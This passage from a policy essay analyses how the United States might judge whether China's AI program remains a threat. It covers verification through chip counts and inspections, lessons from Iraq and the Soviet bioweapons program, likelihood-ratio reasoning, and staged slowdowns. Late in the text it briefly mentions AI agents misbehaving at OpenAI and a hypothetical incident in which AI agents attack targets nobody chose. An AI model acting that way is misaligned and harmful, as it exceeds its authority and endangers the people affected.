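*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly split one training run across several small sites, so a covert project may have no single large building to find, but chips come from very few factories. Inspectors could start immediately, without new technology, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave.

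Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1 percent of the chips on a register had disappeared, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip 95 percent of the time, however large the register was. Chips also burn out, so inspectors would need to ask to see the remains before treating a missing chip as a violation.

Sampling works only for chips that somebody has registered. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, but acknowledge that chips already in circulation would be hard to track. Smuggled chips are the hardest case, because Epoch AI has specific evidence for fewer than half of the 660,000 it thinks reached China. The remaining 360,000 or more exceed the 280,000 chips, or 1.4 percent of the world's stock at that date, that China might be able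 to divert.

Inspectors would also have to check what the declared chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

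| Measure | What it would reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and chip counts | Chips missing from declared sites | Possible now, with access |
| Chip tracking from the factory | New chips that go astray | Possible for new chips; hard for old ones |
| Network recorders and power sensors | Undeclared work at declared sites | Needs research, testing and perhaps millions of devices |
| Security features in chips | A chip's location or activity | Vulnerable to tampering by a determined state |
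| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret sites, and cheating at declared ones | Possible soon; reliability unknown |

Much of this technical work is at an early stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), for example, is a design for equipment that inspectors could not yet install. Every data cable between a cluster and the outside world would have a device that computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of everything that passes through. An auditor could later demand the original data, check it against the fingerprint and have a secure facility examine it without exposing trade secrets. A laboratory could still run a secret project inside the cluster, but it would struggle to get the results out through those cables unnoticed.

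*Introducing Plan A* estimates that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic. They think most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, though they say physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. An agreement signed in early 2027 would therefore have to rely at first on visits, interviews and intelligence.

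Whistleblowers would help reveal violations because large AI projects employ many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's. If each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 76 percent. With only 30 people, it would be 14 percent. Automated research could shrink a covert project's staff, and a state would probably choose loyal people for it.

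Rewards and protection could make whistleblowers more likely to come forward. Scher uses as a model an American program that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which matters more in this case because whistleblowers who are imprisoned would have little use for the money.

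For suspected secret sites, Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power. Governments may hesitate to accuse another state on uncertain evidence, or fear that it will demand an inspection in return. An unused right adds little to *d*, so an agreement on AI might do better to require a certain number of surprise inspections every year, without any accusation.

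Suppose satellites and spies have a 30 percent chance of finding a covert project, chip tracking has a 40 percent chance and whistleblowers have a 50 percent chance. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5), or 79 percent. Finding nothing by any of these methods would then lower a 20 percent suspicion to about 5 percent, compared with about 15 percent using satellites and spies alone. The improvement would be smaller if one well-run security service could defeat all three.

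### Iraq

Inspectors can search thoroughly, find nothing and still leave doubts. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles and let inspectors supervise their destruction. This put the burden of proof on Iraq from the start.

Iraq declared some weapons and hid others. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, without inspectors present and without keeping adequate records. When it later admitted the destruction, it could not prove how much it had destroyed, because it had also got rid of the best evidence that the weapons were gone.

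Iraq also kept lying about its biological weapons program. Inspectors caught it by learning from foreign suppliers that it had imported tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological weapons agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, fled to Jordan, and Iraq handed over a large collection of documents. Kamel told UN inspectors that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, but many Western officials remembered this less well than the lies his defection exposed.

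Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in November 2002, after Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply. They carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites before the American-led invasion in March 2003. They found a few empty chemical warheads and some missiles that flew farther than the UN allowed, but no stockpiles. An Iraqi document suggested that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, told the Security Council that one "must not jump to the conclusion" that unaccounted-for items existed.

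The presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in its *Report to the President* (2005) that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all of" their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts knew that Iraq had hidden weapons before, so they took missing evidence as a sign that it was hiding them again. In effect, they required proof that Iraq had no weapons. The commission thought the suspicion was understandable but faulted the agencies for not telling policymakers how little evidence they had.

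Before the Iraq war, American satellites began photographing suspected chemical weapons sites more often, and analysts mistook the extra activity in the pictures for an increase in what Iraq was doing. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American intelligence officers did not question him properly before the war.

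Saddam Hussein made it easier to conclude, wrongly, that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. Charles Duelfer, who led the final American search for the weapons, found in his *Comprehensive Report* (2004) that Saddam wanted to escape sanctions without letting Iran see that Iraq was weak, so he cooperated with inspectors while leaving some doubt about what he had. According to Duelfer, Saddam surprised his own generals in late 2002 by telling them that Iraq had no such weapons. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on other problems in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020). Every admission of past cheating gave inspectors a new reason for distrust, and Iraqi officials did not always carry out orders to cooperate. Under either explanation, a disarmed state can behave as if it has something to hide.

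Suppose an analyst in November 2002 was 90 percent sure that Iraq had large stockpiles, and thought four months of inspections had an 80 percent chance of finding them if they existed. Inspectors had found none by March, so the analyst should then have been only 64 percent sure, according to the formula for silence. The inspections should have weakened a confident belief that Iraq had stockpiles, though they did not prove that it had disarmed. The American agencies issued no revised estimate before the invasion.

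### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. After signing it, Soviet leaders secretly expanded their weapons program. From 1974 they hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that also made ordinary medicines and vaccines.

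American analysts suspected several sites but could not see inside them. In April 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, which had a military biological laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The United States publicly questioned the Soviet explanation in 1980, but foreign scientists could not investigate in Sverdlovsk. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, one of the best-informed outsiders, found the meat explanation plausible for much of the 1980s.

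The uncertainty ended mainly because insiders left and described the program. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a program far larger than Western governments had suspected. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account. Meselson and colleagues investigated the outbreak in Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed, and reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory.

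The Soviet case shows that even a large staff can produce few defectors. Alibek put the program's workforce at about 60,000, which implies one senior defector in roughly 900,000 person-years over the 15 years before Pasechnik defected. At that rate, a covert AI project with 300 people would have about a 0.2 percent chance of producing one in five years. The comparison understates the chance of a defection, because most Soviet employees knew only a small part of the program and few could travel. But it shows that the earlier assumption of a 0.5 percent chance per person each year could be far too high for a closed state.

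*Espionage in Our AI Future*, a March 2026 article in the CIA's journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills the world with disinformation and noise. It also predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap. Pasechnik's career supports the argument for human sources, since he could explain what years of satellite photographs of Soviet sites had not revealed. Such sources still need to be checked, because some, like Curveball, make false claims.

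Inspections, even poor ones, also worked better than observation from outside. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* (1999) that their hosts had cleaned the laboratories and wasted as much of the visitors' time as they could. The visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, and an employee at one site let slip that scientists there were working with smallpox.

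Soviet officials also misjudged the Americans. The United States had given up its offensive biological weapons program in 1969, but many people in the Soviet program believed this was a lie, and their mistaken belief helped sustain the program. Alibek was one of them until he toured American sites in December 1991 and saw that they were no longer capable of such work.

### What would have told the two cases apart

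Iraq and the Soviet Union shared many of the traits that most alarmed officials. Both had made biological weapons, lied about it and failed to produce records. This history justified investigating both countries closely, but officials could not use it to tell which one still had a program.

| Evidence at the time | Iraq, early 2003 | Soviet Union, 1980s |
|---|---|---|
| Past weapons work | Yes | Yes |
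| Evasion and missing records | Yes | Yes |
| Access for inspectors | Hundreds of inspections | None |
| Result of checking tips on site | No stockpiles | Nobody could check |
| Unexplained event | None comparable | Anthrax deaths near a military laboratory |
| Ability to produce at scale | Damaged by war, inspections and sanctions | Large and growing |

Checks of specific claims were the best guide. In Iraq, American and British agencies gave inspectors the locations of suspected weapons, and the inspectors found none there. Each failed search was evidence against the theory that Iraq had such weapons, because the agencies had chosen places where they expected to find them. In the Soviet Union, nobody could make such visits until 1991. If *d* was, say, 10 percent, an analyst who began the decade 50 percent sure of a Soviet program should still have been 47 percent sure after finding nothing.

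Sverdlovsk was also stronger evidence than Iraq's missing paperwork. People had died of a rare disease near a military laboratory, and the government prevented outsiders from testing its explanation. Those facts were much more likely if the laboratory had accidentally released the disease than if it hadn't. Missing paperwork was almost as likely if Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons as if it had kept them. The records that exposed Iraq in 1995 came from foreign companies and showed that Iraq had received the bacterial growth material.

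This comparison is easier with hindsight. An analyst in 2003 could not have been certain that Iraq was disarmed, and tainted meat does cause anthrax outbreaks. But the differences in access and in what checks found were visible at the time, and in both cases they supported the correct conclusion.

As of December 2026, American inspectors have no right to enter China's AI data centres, just as they had no right to enter Soviet biological weapons sites, so the failure to find a covert project should reduce suspicion only a little. But nobody has publicly reported an AI equivalent of the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, which might be a cyberattack beyond the ability of any published model, or a large chip shipment, documented by suppliers, that China could not explain.

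A sudden silence among researchers is another possible sign of a covert project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin about it. If China's best AI researchers stopped publishing and stopped changing jobs, and their companies did not explain why, the silence would be evidence for a covert project instead of against one. Companies also stop publishing to protect trade secrets, so an analyst would want evidence that chips or electricity were unaccounted for at the same time.

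An agreement with China could easily recreate the problem of Iraq's missing records. Chinese companies that bought smuggled chips are unlikely to have accurate receipts, and some of the chips have burned out. If American officials assumed that every chip in Epoch AI's estimate existed until China presented it, China could declare everything it had and still appear to be hiding hundreds of thousands of chips. The agreement could reduce this danger by allowing China to declare smuggled chips without penalty, and by having inspectors count the physical chips, including broken ones before anyone threw them away.

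## Combining the evidence and deciding

A government that has counted chips, tested models, read speeches and looked for hidden sites still has to reach a single decision, even though some of its findings will conflict. For example, a Chinese company might release an impressive model in the same month that trade records show fewer smuggled servers. Officials need a way to weigh such findings that doesn't depend on news coverage.

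### Likelihood ratios

The comparison that made inspections a better sign of restraint than speeches works for any finding. The number it produces is called a *likelihood ratio*. Here it is the chance of the observation if the threat is live, divided by its chance if the threat has lapsed. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that the threat is live, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. To combine several findings, an analyst multiplies:

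new odds = old odds × first ratio × second ratio × third ratio.

Suppose that in late 2027 an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China is still a threat, and then learns three things. The percentages are invented.

| Finding | Chance if live | Chance if lapsed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's stock of chips has been flat for a year | 20% | 60% | 1/3 |
| Its best model has gained nothing on private tests for a year | 20% | 80% | 1/4 |
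| Its companies are hiring heavily for research on self-improving AI | 60% | 30% | 2 |

Multiplying 1 by 1/3, 1/4 and 2 gives odds of one to six, or a probability of 14 percent. If racing is worthwhile only when that probability is above 20 percent, the United States should stop racing.

### Counting one fact twice

That answer is wrong because the first two findings are not independent. A laboratory that is short of chips will usually produce weak models whether or not the threat has lapsed. China might have few chips and still be a threat if, for example, its researchers were working on a method that needed fewer chips but had not yet produced results.

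Once the analyst knows that the stock of chips is flat, the second ratio must compare how likely weak models are *given* a flat stock. Suppose that chance is 60 percent if the threat is live and 90 percent if it has lapsed. The ratio is then two thirds instead of one quarter. The final odds that the threat is live become four to nine, or 31 percent, so the same three findings now support racing.

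Analysts can also learn more from two findings together than from each separately. A strong model would be unsurprising from a country with plenty of chips, but from a country that seemed short of them, it would suggest that analysts had missed some chips or that the country's researchers had found better methods. Either would be more worrying than the model alone.

The crudest version of the mistake is to count a repeated figure as new evidence. A figure can appear in a company's testimony, a senator's speech and a newspaper, and still come from one guess. The published estimates of chip smuggling are not fully independent either, because they share some assumptions. Before multiplying by a new likelihood ratio, an analyst should ask how surprising the new finding would be to someone who already knew the others.

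### The evidence in December 2026

In the table below, "live" means that China could build AI able to take over AI research soon enough to matter if only American companies stopped.

| Evidence | Direction | Strength | How fast it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Live: enough for today's frontier models, though far less than America has | Strong for copying, weak for overtaking | Months; faster for rented chips |
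| Chip supply | Towards a shortage in 2027 | Weak: new rules, and a possible stockpile in Hong Kong | Days, by order of either government |
| Published models | Live: still improving, three to six months behind | Strong as a minimum | Overnight, with one release |
| Intentions | Mixed: ambitious companies, no visible state crash program | Moderate | An afternoon |
| Intelligence | Almost none either way | Very weak in public | On publication of a new estimate |
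| Possible hidden work | Slightly against a large secret project | Weak without inspections | Months to build, perhaps years to find |

The six rows overlap, so they aren't six independent pieces of evidence. Chip supply affects models, and a hidden project would need chips missing from the count. Chip supply is also the row most favourable to a lapse and one of the easiest to reverse. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' view that new American curbs on chips and an unfinished tariff deal could test the détente between the two countries.

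Together, this evidence seems to put the chance of a live threat between 30 and 70 percent. That range is a judgement, since nobody has measured the ratios, and a reader who trusts American controls more could reasonably give a lower estimate.

The strength of the evidence differs greatly across the four claims that would justify saying the threat has lapsed. China has not stalled. Its models are improving, and chips are still arriving. It may be holding back from a state crash program, but its companies are still pursuing better models, so the claim of restraint is unproven at best. No agreement limits either China or the United States. The two governments decided in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks include no commitment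 to slow development.

Some evidence supports the claim that China is too far behind to matter, but only for a short pause. If restarting takes two months and China advances at America's past pace, a six-month gap allows a pause of about four months, and a three-month gap allows about one month. Theft of an American model would close either gap.

What the United States should do then depends on who has to prove what.

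| Who bears the burden | Should the United States halt alone for good? | Should it pause for three months? |
|---|---|---|
| People who want to race | Yes, unless they show that haste adds little danger | Yes, unless they show the same |
| People who say the threat has lapsed | No | Only if they establish a gap near six months |
| China | No | No, until it opens its data centres |
| Nobody; compare expected harms | No at a 20% threshold, yes at 80% | Yes if the gap is near six months |

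The 20 and 80 percent thresholds reflect different guesses about how much danger racing adds and removes. At 80 percent, a permanent halt looks right even at the top of the range, so the answer in the middle column depends more on American safety than on news from China.

The size of the gap matters more for the three-month pause. On the earlier figures, the pause is worthwhile only if the threat is less than 50 percent likely to be live, which is in the middle of the range. If the gap is really six months, the pause might reduce protection by no more than the half point of risk it removes, and would then be worthwhile at any probability short of certainty.

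### Who should judge

Almost everyone who knows enough to make this assessment gains from a particular answer. AI developers, for example, can resist regulation by pointing to a continuing Chinese threat. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what developers told the federal government when it asked for advice on an AI plan. Google described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome", and Amazon argued that open markets would best serve national security.

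A developer that is ahead can also gain from a slower race. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning, and preparing to go public, when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere but does not want to trust him with so much power. Anthropic would also benefit from tighter chip controls, since they hold back its Chinese competitors. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the Senate, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says America's task is largely to avoid squandering its advantage.

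Nvidia sells to American companies that are racing and would like to sell more to Chinese ones, so it gains if Washington believes both that the race must go on and that chip controls don't work. Intelligence agencies and armed services can get more funding by finding a threat, as the Air Force could during the missile gap. The public also blames them more for a surprise attack than for a false alarm.

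*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a charge that many prominent promoters of the race "stand to benefit from it directly". The charge is fair, but critics of the race have a stake too. A campaigner who has spent years calling for a pause would find it hard to announce that China was about to win.

None of this makes their claims false. Chhabra's point about chips, for example, fits much of the independent evidence. But people with a stake can misread evidence without noticing, as Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of volunteers the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. When the volunteers learned their roles before reading, 28 percent of pairs failed to agree,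 compared with 6 percent when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their side early had apparently changed how they read the documents.

The result is a good reason to estimate likelihood ratios before the findings arrive, when analysts don't yet know which conclusion the ratios will support. Doing so helps less when analysts already know which conclusion their employer needs.

Governments also control what evidence everyone else can see. In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argues that the Bush administration could exaggerate the danger from Iraq partly because it controlled the release of intelligence and because the press and the opposition deferred to the president on foreign policy. A White House that wanted to race could exaggerate the danger from a rival's AI program in the same way, and one that wanted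 a trade deal could understate it.

**Government testers** have the best access. CAISI has tested Chinese models, and intelligence agencies could share secrets with it. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) describes a White House plan to vet frontier models before their wide release, which would expand CAISI's work. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also decides on chip exports, and it answers to a president who opposes a slowdown. Britain's AISI is a partial check, because it can run the same tests for a different government.

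**Independent panels** have fewer conflicts of interest but less access. Siegler also mentions a proposal by Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, for a standards body to test models across the industry. It would need members from outside the industry to avoid sharing the industry's interests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, set a useful precedent with its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review, and METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence the public could not see. A panel on China could mark its use of classified evidence in the same way, but it could not expect Chinese laboratories to answer its questions.

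**Joint bodies** could get those answers, since China would be a member. The current talks are a modest start, meant to share testing methods and provide a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But American support is unsteady. Less than a week after the White House announced the talks, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that Trump was rejecting calls for closer cooperation. A joint body would also be a poor judge of whether China was cheating, because China could block the finding.

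The best arrangement would probably divide the work. A joint body could collect facts, government testers could measure models, and an independent panel with security clearances could publish a probability, its confidence and any dissents. The panel should include people who expect opposite answers. Elected officials would still choose the threshold, because weighing the harms on each side is a political judgment, but they would have to explain publicly any departure from the panel's estimate.

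### Slowing down in stages

Officials can reduce the harm from a wrong judgement by choosing a speed between full speed and a halt. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power it uses, while people go on using existing AI. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The American laboratory could therefore use twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese laboratory does and still have 43 percent of its own left for safety, security and customers.

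Parrack thinks the American lead would grow even then. That is optimistic if much of China's progress comes from copying, because a Chinese laboratory that copies well can keep up while doing less of its own research. The plan would work better if American companies used some of the spare capacity to protect their models.

Some slowdowns that sound substantial would cause very little delay. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he has proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a much more capable new model to help build its successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project models the effects in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

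| Measure | Median delay to dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months |

The waiting-period figures refer to the full automation of AI research and assume that companies observe the waiting periods throughout. Lifland calls the estimates for the longer period highly uncertain and thinks the model somewhat understates the effect of delaying a training run. Even so, a two-month delay would fit within a three-month lead, leaving only a month.

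Lifland would go much further. He wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. His case depends on his view that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. If one extra year would be enough, as Amodei sometimes suggests, the United States would have less need for China to agree to a slowdown.

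A conditional offer would also provide evidence, now missing, of what China does when America slows down. Suppose Washington stopped the largest American training runs for a month, opened one data centre to Chinese inspectors and promised to continue if China opened a comparable one. If 30 percent of restrained governments and only 2 percent of racing ones would accept, acceptance would cut the odds that China is racing by a factor of 15. Refusal would raise them only by a factor of 1.4, since most restrained governments would refuse too. The offer could therefore greatly reassure Americans, but its failure would not prove that China was racing.

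The offer would have to come from the US government, because a promise from Anthropic would do little to settle Chinese worries about the Pentagon. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which draws on international relations research for ways to reassure rivals, directs most of its proposals at Washington because the military and other parts of the government would presumably carry out the actions that other countries fear.

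Every stage needs a review date. The Manhattan Project had none, and it continued after its original reason had gone. Late February 2027 would suit a first review, because by then the trade truce will have been extended or will have expired, and the licence deadline for overseas data centres will have passed. The default matters as much as the date, because it determines whether supporters must make the case for renewing a slowdown at each review or opponents must make the case for ending it.

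Between reviews, certain events should lead companies to resume faster work at once:

- The gap on the agreed private tests falls below a set number of months.
- A Chinese model passes a named test of automated AI research.
- Chinese officials move large numbers of chips or researchers into one project.
- China blocks an inspection that it had accepted.

Suppose each of the four triggers has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in any quarter and a 60 percent chance of going off if China has begun to rush. If the four are independent and any one is enough, the United States has a 19 percent chance of restarting on a false alarm and a 97 percent chance of catching a real rush. Requiring two triggers cuts false restarts to about 1 percent but catches only 82 percent of real rushes. A compromise is to let one trigger start preparations and require a second, or a week of further testing, before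 companies return to full speed.

Some triggers should work in the other direction. One of Barnett and Scher's open research questions is how an American national project could recognise that its strategy was too dangerous. A serious incident in which AI agents attacked targets nobody had chosen would be an obvious candidate for such a trigger, whatever China was doing.

### The cost of stopping and starting

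An opponent of staged slowdowns can reply that each one does damage, because researchers may leave and a laboratory takes time to regain its pace. With a published end date, American companies could also save up chips and ideas to use once the limit ends, and China could treat the pause as its one chance to catch up. The race might then be closer and more reckless than if nobody had slowed down.

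Siegler compares the industry's hesitation in the summer of 2026 to a Formula One race under a caution flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. The comparison supports the objection to a pause better than it supports a pause, because under a safety car the other cars bunch up behind the leader, who loses most of the advantage built up before the accident. China has also not agreed to slow down.

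Haste causes stoppages too. Parrack writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this, though nobody can say how much, and an unplanned stop doesn't prove that a planned one would have set the company back only a little.

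The objection is strongest against repeated full halts and much weaker against a cap. Under a cap, researchers stay in their jobs, and the spare chips run safety experiments or serve customers. Officials can raise a cap gradually, with new safety tests at each step, so no single day is worth preparing a sprint for. China could still try to rush while the cap was in force, but American companies would be working throughout and would not need two months to restart.
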